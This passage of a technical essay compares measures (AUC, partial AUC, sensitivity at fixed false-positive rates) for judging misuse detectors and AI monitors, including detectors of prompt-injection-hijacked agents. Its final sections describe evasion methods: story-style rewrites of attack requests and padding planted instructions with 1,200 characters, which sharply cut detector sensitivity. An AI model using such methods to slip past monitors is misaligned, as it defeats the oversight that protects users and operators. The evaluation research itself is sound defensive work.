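| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 66% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 78% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 88% | 88% |
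| 50% | 0 | 98% | 94% |

If 100 of a million messages are harmful, each detector raises about 1,000 false alarms at the 0.1% false positive rate. Detector A catches 14 of the harmful messages and detector D catches 51.

At a threshold of t, detector A's sensitivity is Φ(2 − t) and detector D's is Φ((3.16 − t)/2). These are equal at t ≈ 0.84, so the curves cross at a false positive rate of 20%. Detector D leads at every lower rate, by a total area of about 0.019. Detector A leads at almost every higher rate, and its net lead there has the same area. The two leads therefore cancel in the AUC, even though every misuse team would want D's advantage and none could use A's.

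AUC can also rank the two detectors in the wrong order. If we lower the mean of detector D's harmful scores to 0.91, its AUC falls to 0.66, far below detector A's 0.92. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, detector D still catches 14% of harmful cases, the same share as detector A.

A detector with the same shape as detector A needs an AUC of 0.961 to catch 80% of harm at a false positive rate of 5%, 0.987 at 1%, and 0.997 at 0.1%. Most of the difference in AUC between a mediocre detector and a very good one is therefore in the second and third decimal places.

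### Partial AUC

The obvious remedy is to measure only the part of the curve that matters. Donna McClish and others proposed this in 1989 as the partial AUC:

partial AUC = ∫ sensitivity(x) dx, from x₁ to x₂

Dividing the area under the ROC curve between x₁ and x₂ by the width, x₂ − x₁, gives the average sensitivity over that range of false positive rates. From 0 to 1%, the average is 0.26 for detector A and 0.60 for detector D.

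These values need a different scale from AUC, because random scores would average only 0.005 in this range. McClish later proposed a standardised version:

standardised partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (partial AUC − min) / (max − min)]

For a range from 0 to β, the minimum is β²/2, the area under the diagonal, and the maximum is β. Random scores again get 0.5 and perfect scores get 1. Detector A gets 0.63 and detector D gets 0.80.

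Carrington and colleagues make two criticisms of the plain partial AUC. Average sensitivity always rises towards the right of the plot, so it can't show where on the curve a detector does best. The partial AUC also reflects specificity only through the limits of the range. They cite a review that called two tests equally effective because their partial areas were similar, although one had a specificity of 78% to 95% and the other 50% to 60%. Neither criticism matters much to a team that compares detectors over the same narrow range, because specificity is close to 1 throughout that range.

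Su and colleagues object that someone has to choose the cut-off beforehand, and that the choice is subjective. A misuse team can at least base the cut-off on how many false alarms its reviewers can handle, but the result may still depend on whether the range ends at 0.1% or 1%.

The partial AUC also has a horizontal version, which averages specificity over a range of sensitivities. It suits people who must catch at least a certain share of positives. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* (Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues, 2020) describes a study that compared a computer with radiologists at finding cancer in mammograms, counting only sensitivities of at least 0.9. The computer was better in that range (p = 0.03), but the full AUCs did not differ significantly (p = 0.21).

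To catch 90% of harmful cases, detector A has to flag 24% of harmless ones, compared with 27% for detector D. A developer who insists on 90% sensitivity would therefore choose detector A, but neither detector is usable on heavy traffic at that threshold.

We can also set both limits at once. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* covers a measure that counts only the area where sensitivity is high enough and the false positive rate is low enough. If we require at least 50% sensitivity below a false positive rate of 0.1%, detector A scores zero. The original method's running time grows with the number of positives times the number of negatives, so it can be slow for a detector tested on millions of harmless messages.

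### The concordant partial AUC

The whole AUC has three readings: the share of pairs in the right order, the average sensitivity and the average specificity. The 2020 paper set out to find a partial measure that keeps all three. Its "concordant partial AUC" is half the sum of the vertical and horizontal partial areas:

concordant partial AUC = ½ ∫ sensitivity(x) dx + ½ ∫ specificity(y) dy

The first integral runs over the part's false positive rates and the second over its sensitivities. In the grid of pairs from the first section, part of the curve covers some columns (harmless cases) and some rows (harmful cases). To get the concordant partial AUC, we count the correctly ordered pairs in those columns, add the number in those rows, and halve the total. If we divide the whole curve into parts, their concordant partial AUCs add up to the AUC.

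To turn this into an average accuracy, the later paper by Carrington and colleagues divides each integral by the length of its own range:

balanced average accuracy of a part = ½ × average sensitivity + ½ × average specificity

Average sensitivity and average specificity are equal over the whole curve but usually differ over part of it. For false positive rates below 1%, detector A has an average sensitivity of 0.264 and an average specificity of 0.997, so its balanced average accuracy is 0.63, compared with 0.80 for detector D.

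The balanced reading works better for a narrow range on the left of the curve, where all the thresholds are strict, than for the whole curve. No single threshold gives detector A the whole-curve balanced accuracy of 0.92, but a threshold of 2.63 does give it a balanced accuracy of 0.63.

However, in such a narrow range the measure adds little information beyond average sensitivity. Average specificity must be between 0.99 and 1, so the measure is always close to ½ × (1 + average sensitivity). This is also why it matches the standardised partial AUC to two decimal places for both detectors.

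The 2020 paper scales the measure differently, and the difference is large when harm is rare. It adds the two areas and divides by the combined length of the two ranges, so the longer range gets more weight. For detector A, the false positive rates cover a length of only 0.01, while the sensitivities cover 0.37. Nearly all the weight therefore goes to specificity, and detector A scores 0.98, which is misleading because it catches only 26% of harmful cases on average in this range. Anyone who reports a concordant partial AUC for a misuse detector should use equal weights and say so.

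### Predicting deaths from sepsis

Carrington and colleagues applied their method to a study of intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 32.4% died within 96 hours. The study compared four ways of predicting these deaths: a neural network that used blood gas measurements, logistic regression, the level of lactate in the blood, and SOFA, a clinical score for organ failure. Carrington and colleagues divided the range of false positive rates into thirds and treated the lowest third as the most relevant, because the doctors wanted to identify high-risk patients with few false alarms.

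The last two columns of this table compare the mean of the two averages with the balanced average accuracy in the paper.

| Model | AUC | Average sensitivity, lowest third | Average specificity, lowest third | Mean of the two | Value in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Lactate | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
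| SOFA | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Logistic regression has an AUC of 0.82, but it detects only 67% of deaths on average in the range that matters, the left third of the false positive axis. Some of this drop would happen with any model, because sensitivity is always lowest at low false positive rates. The gaps between models are more informative. Logistic regression's average sensitivity in this range is nine points higher than lactate's, but its AUC is only two points higher. The nine-point gap covers a third of the axis, so it adds only three points to the AUC difference, and lactate's higher average sensitivity in the middle third (0.88 compared with 0.84) removes about one of them.

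The four models rank in the same order on every measure, so AUC wouldn't have led anyone to choose the wrong one. But it would have made logistic regression and lactate look nearly interchangeable.

The paper's balanced average accuracies for the lowest third are four to eight points higher than its own formula gives. They are consistent with the older scaling, which favors specificity here. The paper also calls SOFA's average sensitivity of 39% "worse than chance", but random scores would average about 17% in this range.

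When a third of the patients die, a third of the horizontal axis is a reasonable range. A misuse team would need a range perhaps a hundred times narrower, and AUC could hide much larger gaps within that range.

### Sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate

A team that knows its limit on false alarms can report the sensitivity at that limit, which can be interpreted without an integral. At a limit of 0.1%, sensitivity is 14% for detector A and 51% for detector D.

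The drawback of comparing detectors at one false positive rate is that the result depends on a single point of each curve. McClish compared two ROC curves for readings of CT scans, made with and without the patient's history. They differed significantly at a false positive rate of 10%, but not on average over rates from 0 to 10%. A developer who can choose the rate could also pick the one that makes a new detector look best.

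A hard limit also causes difficulty during development, because two almost identical detectors can fall on either side of it, so that one passes and the other fails. Kramár and colleagues tried a measure with hard cut-offs for the false positive rate, but gave it up because these jumps between passing and failing made it too confusing.

Developers set the threshold on one collection of harmless cases and then use it on others, so the actual false positive rate may differ from their target.

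### Activation monitors at fixed thresholds

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tests how well a high AUROC carries over to performance at fixed thresholds. It compares activation monitors, which are probes on a model's activations, with monitors that use only the text and monitors that use both.

One task was to recognise high-stakes messages. Another was to predict, before a small Llama model wrote anything, whether it would refuse a request. Like misuse detection, both tasks require a probe to sort inputs into two classes.

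Gao used separate calibration data to set two thresholds, one to keep the false positive rate below 5% and the other to keep it below 10%, each with 95% confidence. Gao then left both unchanged for the test. To pass, a monitor had to reach a sensitivity of 0.80 at both thresholds. The table shows the results for the 5% threshold.

| Task | Monitor | AUROC | Sensitivity | Actual false positive rate |
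|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | Text | 0.940 | 0.38 | 0.3% |
| High-stakes messages | Activations | 0.945 | 0.50 | 1.0% |
| High-stakes messages | Both | 0.957 | 0.64 | 0.7% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 0.61 | 4.7% |
| Refusals | Activations | 0.934 | 0.72 | 1.8% |
| Refusals | Both | 0.935 | 0.72 | 2.4% |

The combined monitors had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 but missed 36% and 28% of the positives. At the 10% threshold, their sensitivities were 0.74 and 0.78, still below 0.80.

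The thresholds were stricter than their labels. The actual false positive rates were 0.7% and 2.4%, partly because the confidence requirement adds a safety margin when there are few negatives to calibrate on. So these results don't show what the monitors would catch at a true false positive rate of 5%. For refusals, though, the margin explains only part of the shortfall in sensitivity. When Gao removed it, the activation monitor's sensitivity at the 5% threshold rose only from 0.72 to 0.75.

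Gao chose the bar of 0.80, and a detector shaped like detector A would need an AUC of 0.961 to reach it at 5%. The comparison between monitors doesn't depend on that bar. On high-stakes messages, adding activations to the text raised AUROC by less than 0.02 but raised sensitivity by 26 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 43). A reader who saw only the AUROCs might well have decided that the probe wasn't worth adding.

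A further test used an AI agent that had read a tool result containing planted instructions. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 for predicting whether the agent would follow them, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did. The AUROC is calculated over individual attempts, whereas each of the 38 cases groups up to ten attempts at the same task. Gao considers 38 cases slightly too few for a formal verdict.

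Gao also tried training a refusal monitor to maximize partial AUC for false positive rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while sensitivity at the 10% threshold rose from 0.78 to 0.81 and false positives became rarer. We would expect this pattern if AUROC gives weight to thresholds a deployed detector wouldn't use. But the same approach at the 5% threshold cut sensitivity from 0.72 to 0.57, so training for a particular part of the curve doesn't guarantee a better detector there. Gao had also looked at the test data before trying either version.

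### What developers report

The methods papers from earlier sections mostly use AUC to compare detectors. Anthropic and Google instead report error rates at chosen thresholds for detectors built for their own products.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its detectors raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's summary of the work describes this increase as not statistically significant. The benefit was a drop in the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test, according to the same summary.

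Cunningham and colleagues report similar figures for the newer system, which flagged 0.05% of traffic during its month-long trial. To measure robustness, they paid people to attack the system and counted the serious vulnerabilities. They found one in about 198,000 attempts.

When they compare individual classifiers, they come close to reporting sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate. They set each threshold so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, then measure how many attacks succeed on a stored set of about 7,000 exchanges. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against their best probe.

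The flag rate on real traffic includes correct flags, but when harm is rare it is close to the false positive rate. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, correct flags would account for 0.01 percentage points of the 0.05% flag rate, leaving a false positive rate of about 0.04%. Developers can therefore estimate the false positive rate from real traffic without labelling it. They can't estimate misses this way, so Anthropic's flag rate comes from ordinary users, while its results on misses come from people attacking the system. This is probably the best evidence available, but it doesn't show what share of real misuse the system catches.

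Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report a false positive rate for each of four sets of harmless prompts and a miss rate for each of five sets of attacks, which shows differences that an overall average would hide. The probe they selected for further study flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless short questions about cybersecurity. It missed between 2% and 42% of attacks, depending on the set.

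They do combine the error rates into one number to set thresholds and rank detectors. False positives on ordinary traffic get a weight of 50, misses get 5, and false positives on harmless security questions get 2. They choose the threshold using only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the only weights that matter for that choice are the first two, which have a ratio of 10 to 1. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, this weighting amounts to counting a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

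This is the kind of explicit weighting that Hand asked for, and the choice of weights greatly affects the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted judge, ranks first when misses have a weight of 5 but eighth when they have a weight of 1, which the researchers had used earlier. They publish both sets of results and all the separate error rates, so readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

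### The case for the whole curve

The best argument for AUC is that it uses all the data. A comparison at strict thresholds depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores, so with small samples it may miss a real difference between detectors.

Parodi, Verda and colleagues (2022) point out in *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* that one number can determine an entire ROC curve if the curve has a regular shape. Detector A's curve is an example, because its scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes. When two detectors' curves both have this shape, the detector with the higher AUC has the higher sensitivity at every false positive rate. Comparing their full AUCs is then also a way to tell which is better at low false positive rates, and it has more statistical power than comparing only that part of the curves.

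One example compares two genes as markers of ovarian cancer, measured in 30 cancerous and 23 normal tissue samples. Their AUCs, 0.839 and 0.625, differed significantly (p = 0.027), but their partial AUCs for false positive rates up to 20% did not (p = 0.141).

In another example from Parodi and colleagues, by contrast, two tumour markers for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, had AUCs of 0.842 and 0.760, a difference that was only marginally significant (p = 0.043). One of the curves was clearly lopsided, and the difference between the partial AUCs was highly significant (p < 0.001). They therefore recommend testing the shape of both curves first, and comparing whole AUCs only if neither curve departs from the regular form.

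This advice is sensible for a range of false positive rates up to 20%, but it's much less reliable at 0.1%. The paper's formula for a regular curve assumes a constant odds ratio, meaning that the odds of a flag are higher for positives than for negatives by the same factor at every threshold. The paper treats this as equivalent to assuming normal scores with equal spread. The two curves are close over most of the plot, but they separate at the left edge. With an AUC of 0.921, the constant-odds curve has a sensitivity of 26% at a false positive rate of 1% and 3% at 0.1%, while Detector A has sensitivities of 37% and 14%. It would be hard to distinguish these curves with a few dozen samples, even though Detector A would catch four times as much harm at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

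AUC is easier to justify early in development, when there are many candidates and no threshold has been chosen. Su and colleagues describe researchers who use AUC to narrow hundreds of possible biomarkers to a handful and then compare their full ROC curves.

A second case study by Carrington and colleagues gives this some support. They tuned a model to predict whether breast cancer would return in 686 patients, first to maximize AUC and then to maximize average sensitivity in the highest-risk of six groups. Tuning for that group did not improve its average sensitivity, which was 22.6%, compared with 22.9% when tuning for AUC. But when they compared finished models, a support vector machine and a random forest with similar AUCs differed significantly in the highest-risk group.

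Screening by AUC can still discard a useful detector. The version of detector D with an AUC of 0.66 would probably be dropped in the first round, although it matches detector A at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A team that knows it must work at that rate should check sensitivity there before dropping any candidate, provided it has enough harmless cases to measure such a low rate.

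## Whether scores keep their distribution when the base rate changes

Every projection to rare harm so far has assumed that a detector's score distributions for harmful and for harmless cases stay the same whether harm makes up half of the cases or one in 10,000. Abbasi and colleagues make this assumption when they project a detector's precision to a 2% attack rate. People who like AUC because it ignores the base rate usually make it too.

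Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, described two situations in which it is unreasonable to assume that scores keep their distribution within each class when the base rate changes. A class may contain subclasses that grow or shrink at different rates, or the class of a case may depend causally on its attributes. Researchers disagree about how often the assumption holds, but not about what follows when it does.

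### What a pure base-rate shift changes

In a pure base-rate shift, harm becomes more or less common while the score distribution within each class stays the same. This would happen if twice as many people asked for help with cyberattacks, with the same mix of requests, and everyone else's use stayed the same. Statisticians call it label shift or, as in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), prior probability shift.

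The next table compares detector A at two base rates, with a threshold of 3 wherever a measure needs one.

| | Half of cases harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Sensitivity | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| False positive rate | 0.00135 | 0.00135 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.579 | 0.579 |
| Accuracy | 0.579 | 0.9986 |
| Precision | 99% | 1.2% |
| Chance of harm at a score of exactly 3 | 98% | 0.5% |
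| Best threshold if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm | −2.45 | 2.15 |

The first four rows and the whole ROC curve stay the same because each class contributes to them separately. The other rows depend on the number of cases in each class, so a threshold that was right for the test set can be badly wrong for real traffic.

### Correcting scores for the new base rate

A score that was calibrated on the test set is no longer calibrated after a pure base-rate shift, but a simple formula repairs it. If the base rate goes from p to q, then:

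new odds of harm = old odds × [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

On a balanced set, p is one half, so the new odds are the old odds multiplied by q/(1 − q). A calibrated score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. At a base rate of one in 10,000, those odds become 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%.

| Calibrated score on a balanced set | Chance of harm at 1 in 100 | Chance of harm at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
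| 0.5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 50% |

Banks use the same correction when they apply a loan-default model to a portfolio with a different default rate. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, notes that the correction always keeps scores in the same order. The correction therefore doesn't change AUC, and neither does a shift in the base rate alone. If AUC changes by more than sampling error, something other than the base rate has changed too.

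AUC can stay the same when the distribution of scores changes. If misuse changed so that detector A's scores for harmful cases were distributed like detector D's, AUC would stay at 0.921, but sensitivity at a false positive rate of 0.1% would rise from 14% to 51%.

The correction also needs scores that were calibrated to begin with, but Flores and colleagues point out that calibration matters only in the range where a decision might change. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and the base rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 100. The best threshold then lies between about 0.09 and 0.91 on the balanced scale, and calibration errors outside that range do no harm. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the range is 0.99 to 0.9999. Checking calibration there takes far more data, because the difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 is only nine cases in 10,000.

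### Changes in the kinds of cases

The subclasses that worried Webb and Ting affect AUC in a way we can calculate exactly. AUC is the share of pairs in the right order, so we can sort the pairs by the kind of positive and the kind of negative in them. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the shares of each kind of positive, and b₁, b₂ and so on the shares of each kind of negative, then:

AUC = sum of aᵢ × bⱼ × AUCᵢⱼ

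Here AUCᵢⱼ is the AUC for positives of kind i against negatives of kind j. A detector might have an AUC of 0.99 against easy negatives, such as requests for recipes, and 0.70 against hard ones, such as questions from people who defend computer networks. With the base rate fixed, this detector's overall AUC is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.845 if half of the negatives are hard, and 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.987 if 1% are.

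Developers often deliberately fill a test set with hard negatives, so the AUC on real traffic may well be higher than the one they report. But even when hard negatives are too rare in real traffic to affect the AUC much, they can make up most of the reviewers' queue. Suppose the detector flags 10% of hard negatives and 0.01% of easy ones. If 1% of the negatives are hard, they produce about 91% of all false alarms.

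Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, defend ROC curves but concede that the distribution of scores within a class can change when the base rate changes. Their example is mobile phone fraud. Legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies, and there are different types of fraudster too. If fraud rises because one type of fraudster becomes more active, the mix of fraud cases also changes, and a detector's sensitivity may change with it.

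### When the prompt determines the harm

In Webb and Ting's other situation, the features used to predict the class also cause it. Their example, according to Fawcett and Flach, was a golfer who plays only when free and when conditions are pleasant. The golfer plays more often if the weather improves or if he or she has more free time. Those changes also affect what days with and without golf are like, so we have no reason to expect a predictor of golf to keep the same error rates.

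Fawcett and Flach reply that in many problems the class causes the features, rather than the reverse. For example, an infection causes fever and coughing. In an epidemic more people are infected, but unless the organism mutates, infected people have the same symptoms in the same proportions as before. If more of a factory's heating elements wear out, it makes more faulty fluorescent tubes, but each fault produces the same test results as before. They argue that the ROC curve should not change in such cases, and they make no claim about which kind of problem is more common.

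An example shows how much the direction matters. Suppose that prompts fall into three groups with harm rates of 0.01%, 1% and 50%, and that a detector gives each prompt its group's harm rate as a score. Only the mix of groups differs between the test set and real traffic. The test set has equal shares of the three groups, while real traffic is 98% from the first group, 1.9% from the second and 0.1% from the third. The last three rows of the table are for a detector that flags only the third group.

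| | Equal shares | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 17% | 0.08% |
| AUC | 0.894 | 0.934 |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 63% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 0.05% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |

The base rate falls by a factor of more than 200, but precision doesn't change. The scores also stay calibrated, because a prompt from the third group is harmful half the time wherever it appears. If a developer wrongly assumed a pure base-rate shift, the odds correction would turn the score of 0.5 into about 0.4%, and the precision formula from the discussion of rare alerts would also give 0.4%. The developer might then switch off a detector that is right about half of its alerts. Misses do become a problem, though, which the test set doesn't show. They rise from 2% of harmful prompts to 37%, because much of the remaining harm now comes from groups that look safe.

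van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, turns this contrast into a general rule for medicine. A prognosis usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. If only the mix of patients changes, a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated, but its AUC will usually move. A diagnosis usually infers a cause from its effects, such as a current heart attack from chest pain. If only the frequency of the disease changes, AUC stays the same and calibration is lost. When some third factor causes both the features and the outcome, and that factor changes, neither is safe.

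van Amsterdam tested the rule on 1,170 studies that had tried out models of heart and circulatory disease on new patients. The change in AUC between the original study and the new one, measured relative to how far the original AUC exceeded 0.5, varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1, comparing variances). That is the predicted pattern, but only 16 of the 1,170 studies tested diagnostic models. The data also had no usable figures on calibration, so van Amsterdam could check only half of the rule.

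### How medical tests behave at different prevalences

Medical researchers have more direct evidence on whether sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. In *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) collected 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, they sorted the studies into four groups by how common the disease was among each study's patients.

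| Prevalence within the meta-analysis | Odds of detecting a sick patient | Odds of clearing a healthy patient |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) |
| Second quarter | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| Third quarter | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Highest quarter | 1.47 | 0.47 |

For a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in the lowest quarter, these odds ratios imply a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 81% in the highest. The share of healthy patients who test positive would nearly double, from 10% to about 19%. Accuracy can change much more for individual tests. Murad and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 23 meta-analyses in which some changes reached 40 percentage points. That analysis also found lower specificity at higher prevalence, but it found no regular pattern for sensitivity, perhaps because the analysis was much smaller.

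The number of sick patients can't by itself change a test's result for any one of them, so something else must vary with prevalence. The best-supported explanation is the spectrum effect. A specialist clinic sees more disease than a family doctor does, and also more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Its healthy patients are harder to clear because a doctor referred them when something looked wrong. Murad and colleagues also mention errors in the reference test used to decide who is sick, and note that part of the association may be a statistical effect of calculating prevalence and accuracy from the same small samples.

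Many diseases are also a matter of degree. Diabetes, for example, is defined as blood sugar above a chosen line, and people near the line are the easiest to misclassify. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models this with a continuous trait and a fixed line. When the average level of the trait falls, the disease becomes rarer, specificity rises and sensitivity falls. Sensitivity and specificity vary by up to 30% in the model, and the likelihood ratios by a factor of ten. The three prompt groups follow the same pattern. Misuse is arguably a matter of degree too, since whoever writes a policy has to draw a line somewhere between a chemistry lesson and a recipe for a weapon.

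If misuse behaves like this, a detector will raise false alarms less often on real traffic than on its test set, but it will miss a larger share of the misuse. The medical results support this only loosely. Half of the meta-analyses had a typical prevalence between about 12% and 41%, far above the rates of most misuse. Murad and colleagues also left out case-control studies, in which researchers recruit sick and healthy people separately and so set the prevalence themselves. Most test sets for misuse detectors have that design, so their base rate may be unrelated to how hard the cases are.

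### Detectors of hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues tested several of these problems on the same set of AI detectors. The detectors look for agents that an attacker has hijacked by planting instructions in something they read, such as an email or a web page. Each detector scores the record of an agent's tool calls after the session ends.

The data come from two benchmarks, AgentDrift and AgentDojo. AgentDrift has 12,536 artificial records from five areas of work, including email, banking and medicine. These include attacks, ordinary sessions, and "hard negatives", which are harmless. AgentDojo has recorded runs of real models on office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. After filtering, 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 harmless ones remained from AgentDojo.

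The behavioural model is a logistic regression on ten simple features, such as the number of calls and the length of tool outputs. The combined model adds counts of which tools the agent used. The sequence model is a small neural network that also takes in the order of the calls. The text model uses the words in the full record, including the attacker's. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released, which asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. They ran it once with Llama 3.3 70B and once with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

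For the trained models, they set the threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. The monitor used its own decision rule. These are the results on AgentDrift, with precision projected to a 2% attack rate:

| Detector | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural model | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
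| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 |
| Text model | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0 of 825 | at least 0.77 |
| Monitor with Llama | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 |
| Monitor with Claude | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 |

The combined model has a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but it would raise about 12 false alerts for each correct one. At an attack rate of one in 1,000, its precision would be 0.4%.

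Precision depends about as much on the kind of negative as on the attack rate. The combined model flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its projected precision is therefore 0.117 if all harmless sessions are ordinary and 0.039 if they are all hard. The table's 0.076 comes from a test pool in which 27% of the negatives were hard, and nobody has measured that share in real use. With the same mix of negatives, halving the attack rate to 1% would also lower precision to 0.039.

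Abbasi and colleagues then hid the names of some tools at test time to simulate an agent using tools that were new to the detector. The attacks and the harmless sessions stayed the same. The sequence model ranked cases best and the behavioural model worst when every tool was familiar, but the order reversed when none were.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, none familiar | False positive rate, all familiar | False positive rate, none familiar |
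|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural model | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.045 | 0.737 |

The behavioural model doesn't use tool names, so hiding them has no effect on it. The other two models no longer outperformed it when about half of the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools. A team that picked the sequence model for its AUROC, then gave its agents a new set of tools, could end up with the worst of the three.

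The cause was the sequence model's placeholder for unknown tools. No training record contained the placeholder, so training never gave it a useful value. When Abbasi and colleagues randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training, the AUROC with no familiar tools rose from 0.674 to 0.794 and the false positive rate stayed at or below 7%.

Handling unfamiliar tool names doesn't solve the threshold problem in general. Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector that represented each step as an embedding of its meaning, so new tool names caused it no special difficulty. When they held out a whole area of work from training, its AUROC stayed above 0.9, but its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6%, depending on the area, and its sensitivity in banking fell to 0.345. The scores of both classes can shift up or down together with hardly any effect on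 AUC, which leaves a fixed threshold in the wrong place.

The detectors failed most when Abbasi and colleagues trained them on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, no better than chance. The text model scored 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo, but 0.520 when trained on AgentDrift instead.

The words that separated the classes explain why, and they suggest that high scores on either benchmark may reflect how its makers built it. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary sessions and only 5% of attacked ones, presumably because the generator used a different template for each kind. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones. A rule that searches for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998, but it also flags 95% of the sessions where the attack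 failed, so it detects attempted attacks whether or not they succeed.

The released monitor, which had no training on either benchmark, did much better. On AgentDojo it reached an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude, though these figures may be slightly too high because Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo. But with Llama it flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions, which gives a precision of 0.096 at a 2% attack rate. With Claude it flagged 3.8%, which gives a precision of 0.320 (95% interval 0.203 to 0.591). On AgentDrift, the Claude version's precision was only 0.054, so whether the monitor seems close to usable depends on the benchmark.

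AgentDojo also gives an example of AUC as an average over subtypes. Counting failed attacks as negatives raises the transferred combined model's AUROC from 0.473 to 0.626, even though the detector and the hijacked sessions stay the same. The 4,987 failed attacks far outnumber the 392 harmless sessions, so they get nearly all the weight in the average. The formula implies that the model's AUC against failed attacks alone is about 0.64.

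This evidence is limited because AgentDrift is artificial, comes from one generator, and has areas of work that share no tools, which is an extreme case. A similar test within AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the behavioural and combined models. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell which difference ruined the transfer. The projections to a 2% attack rate also assume that only the base rate changes, which the rest of the study gives good reasons to doubt. I would treat 0.076 as an illustration of how bad precision can be, and the changes in ranking and false positive rate as the more important result.

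### Which shift a misuse detector faces

Misuse fits both causal pictures to some extent. Criminals' intent produces the text of their requests, much as an infection produces symptoms. If a group of criminals becomes more active and keeps sending the same kinds of requests, the change could be close to a pure base-rate shift. But labellers usually judge the text against a policy, so the label depends on what the prompt contains. When a company launches a coding assistant, the mix of prompts changes, which changes the base rate.

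The move from a test set to real traffic is probably the shift furthest from a change in base rate alone. Developers often look for rare positives among the cases that an earlier detector scored highly, as Markov's team did at OpenAI. Harmful cases that the earlier detector missed are then absent from the test set, which makes a similar new detector look more sensitive than it is. The harmless cases found this way are harder to classify than average, which makes the new detector's false positive rate look higher than it is. These two errors push AUC in opposite directions, and there is no general reason for them to cancel out.

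Synthetic positives add another difference between test data and real traffic. Kramár and colleagues used synthetic conversations to train and test their probes on multi-turn attacks. Real attackers may not write like a language model imitating them, and AgentDrift shows how easily a detector can learn patterns specific to the generator.

Attackers also respond to the detector, unlike infections or faulty heating elements. Kramár and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite each of a set of short cyberattack requests as part of a story, and checked that the target model's replies were still harmful. The probe they selected missed 8.6% of the original requests and 42.5% of the rewritten ones. But it missed only 2.4% of the requests after known jailbreaks had altered them, perhaps because the jailbreaks' odd wording made them stand out.

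Abbasi and colleagues found an even easier way to evade some detectors. In AgentDrift, attacked sessions tend to contain shorter tool outputs, and the attacker writes part of those outputs. Adding 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text cut the combined model's sensitivity from 0.771 to 0.033 and the sequence model's from 0.682 to zero. They didn't test whether agents would still follow the padded instructions.

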